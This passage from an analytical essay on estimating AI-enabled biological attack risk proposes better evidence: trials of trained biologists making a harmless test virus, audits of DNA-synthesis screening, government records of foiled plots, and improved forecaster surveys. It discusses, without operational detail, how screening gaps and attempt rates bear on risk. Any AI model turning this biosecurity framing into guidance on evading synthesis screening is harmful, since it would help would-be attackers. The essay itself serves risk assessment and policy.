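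Trained biologists matter more than novices for the baseline risk, and testing them could be useful even without an AI group. If 20 of 100 biologists made a harmless test virus, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 13% to 29%. Analyst A's 10% and analyst B's 30% would both fall just outside it. With 10 successes among 50 people, the interval would be 11% to 33%, about as wide as the gap between their estimates (own arithmetic). Adding a group that uses AI would show whether trained people gain more from it than novices do, which could greatly change the estimated effect of AI.

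Studies become harder to publish as they get closer to a real attack. For the 2025 trial, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists assessed the risks of publishing and approved the paper. A similar board could release success rates for trained biologists while withholding details of how they succeeded.

Evidence can also be out of date by the time it shapes policy. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 meeting noted that research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Developers could run quicker tests on each new model between laboratory trials, as the METR post proposes. The trials would show whether improvements on the quick tests correspond to better laboratory results.

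Outside testing is still inconsistent. SecureBio reports that some developers give outside evaluators access to their models, but that companies often decide what to test and don't have to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or uses. Virginia passed legislation in 2026 directing a state commission to study a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems against safety standards. Standard tests would make models easier to compare but would not replace laboratory trials.

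### Perseverance and DNA screening

Researchers could study perseverance safely by asking people to learn a difficult, harmless laboratory skill on their own and recording when they stop. The Active Site trial can't show when people would give up, because its participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average.

Estimates of how many people persevere differ widely over long periods. Among people still trying after one month, Righetti's case studies suggest that between 5% and 45% continue for a year, while FRI's forecasters put the share at about 5%. If many volunteers were still practising after a year without pay, people whose estimates assume that novices give up early would have to raise them. However, hobbyists and attackers have different motives, and even a perfect study would do little to change estimates of the baseline risk.

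An audit of DNA-synthesis screening would inform a larger part of the estimate. With permission from the authorities, independent testers would place orders that companies should refuse, then count how many the companies stopped. FRI's median expert estimated that 10% of science graduates could obtain the necessary genetic material. Righetti reports that a large cluster of experts gave much higher figures, some of whom cited private tests.

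Part of this disagreement may come only from some experts having seen data that others have not. If an audit found that companies missed most of the test orders, the median expert should raise their 10% estimate. If it found that companies stopped nearly all of them, the experts who gave higher figures should lower theirs. An audit would cover only one part of operational success.

An audit becomes more valuable if AI makes the laboratory work easier. In the first GovAI scenario with AI, varying operational success across its intervals moves the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.5% to 2.8%, nearly sixfold, compared with about threefold in the baseline (own arithmetic). More people would be able to make a virus in that scenario, so the risk would depend more on the barriers outside the laboratory.

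Publishing the detailed results could show attackers where screening fails. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting suggested releasing general findings to the public and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. An auditor could publish the share of orders that companies stopped and send the details to the companies and regulators. Even then, a low share might encourage someone to try. If auditors therefore published only reassuring results, the public evidence would make screening look better than it is.

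### Foiled plots

Government agencies could use their private records to check the attempt rates Righetti assumes. If people who lack the skills are as likely to try as people who have them, his three groups together would make about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, nearly all by people without biology PhDs (own arithmetic). Most of these attempts would fail.

Over ten years, that comes to about 26 attempts. If the authorities notice only one in ten and several governments pool their records, they should find two or three cases, with about a 7% chance of finding none (own arithmetic). An empty record would therefore be a reason to lower the rates for the two larger groups. These groups account for only about a quarter of the baseline risk but about four fifths of the risk in the first AI scenario (own arithmetic), so the records could be more useful for estimating the effect of AI than the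 present risk.

The records would be less informative about biology PhDs. At Righetti's rate, biology PhDs would make about one attempt every 22 years (own arithmetic). The next table shows how well 30 years without a recorded attempt by a biology PhD would distinguish between the two analysts' estimates, assuming a constant number of PhDs (own arithmetic).

| Share of attempts that authorities detect | Chance of an empty record if A is right | Chance of an empty record if B is right | Evidence in favour of A |
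|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79% | 0.07% | About 1,050 to 1 |
| One in ten | 98% | 49% | 2 to 1 |

Complete records of attempts would almost settle this disagreement. But if the authorities miss nine attempts in ten, a record with no attempts in it is weak evidence. A count of known cases is therefore most useful alongside an estimate of how many the authorities miss.

Agencies could estimate this by comparing separate lists. If one agency knew of 20 cases, another knew of 10 and five appeared on both lists, the first agency would have found half of the second's cases. If it had also found half of all cases, the total would be about 40 (own arithmetic). The method assumes that the agencies find cases independently, which is doubtful if they share tips, and it cannot count people who leave no trace in any record.

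A total for many countries and years would reveal less than individual case reports, but with so few cases, even a total could expose an investigation. Governments also may not want to publish a number that draws attention to the idea. They could instead give the figures to a small group of cleared forecasters, who would publish only their revised estimates. Other people would then have to trust forecasts based on evidence they can't see.

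### Clearer questions

Survey questions are the easiest thing to improve. A survey could tell respondents what AI capabilities and safeguards to assume, and ask separately about accidents, lone actors, larger groups and states. It could ask for each input as well as the final probability. The GovAI model is available as a web calculator, so respondents could enter their own values and say whether they accept the result.

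Righetti paid his expert reviewers $1,000 each and his superforecasters $400 each. At those rates, a 77-person panel like FRI's would cost about $59,000 in fees, roughly 3% of the cost of the Active Site trial (my calculation).

The answers would show which disagreements are worth investigating, though they would not reveal anything new about attackers or laboratories. If respondents in the lowest and highest quarters gave similar attempt rates but very different laboratory success rates, another trial could narrow the gap between their estimates. If they gave similar values for every input but different final answers, they would be using different models or definitions. Righetti also alerted reviewers whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies, which removes some differences unrelated to evidence.

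### Did the forecasters learn or conform?

FRI's second survey comes closest to directly testing whether evidence reduces disagreement. Parry and colleagues attribute the narrower range of forecasts both to the trial result and to forecasters seeing other people's answers.

The survey can't separate the two effects because respondents received both kinds of information before answering again. People also often give less extreme answers the second time because some of their first answers were careless guesses. The survey can't show how much this contributed because it had no comparison group that received neither kind of information. Finally, 12 of the original 77 respondents did not return. If most of them held extreme views, their absence would have narrowed the range even if nobody changed their mind.

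There is some evidence that respondents learned from the trial. They lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. People reasoning from the trial would do this, because it measured laboratory skill and provided little evidence about accidents or intent.

Other results suggest that the trial was not the only influence. Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 (40%) lowered their outbreak forecast, as did six of the 15 who had predicted the trial best (also 40%, own arithmetic). The trial should have surprised these 15 least, so if surprise had been the main reason for revising, a smaller share of them should have lowered their forecasts. With only 15 people, this could easily be chance, and even they may have expected AI to help more than it did.

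The trial alone also does not easily explain why nine people raised their forecasts, since most respondents had expected more novices to succeed than did. Some of the nine may have moved towards the group's median. Others may have expected almost no novices to succeed, in which case the result was a reason to raise their forecasts.

A narrower range in percentage points can also be mistaken for closer agreement. If everyone had cut their forecast by a third, the quartiles would have fallen from 0.005% and 1% to about 0.003% and 0.67%. The gap between them would have shrunk by a third, but the upper quartile would still be 200 times the lower (own arithmetic).

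A forecaster who learns that 76 informed people disagree with them has a reason to be less confident and to move towards the others' forecasts, especially on a probability that nobody can check. But if most of the panel had read the same reports and shared the same error, the forecasts would converge without becoming more accurate.

A better design would randomly assign respondents to see the trial result, the other forecasts, both or neither. Splitting 77 people this way would leave only about 19 in each group, so the survey would need a larger panel. An easier check would be to include some questions the trial result had no bearing on, such as how often laboratory accidents start epidemics. If answers to those questions also converged, the trial result could not explain that convergence.
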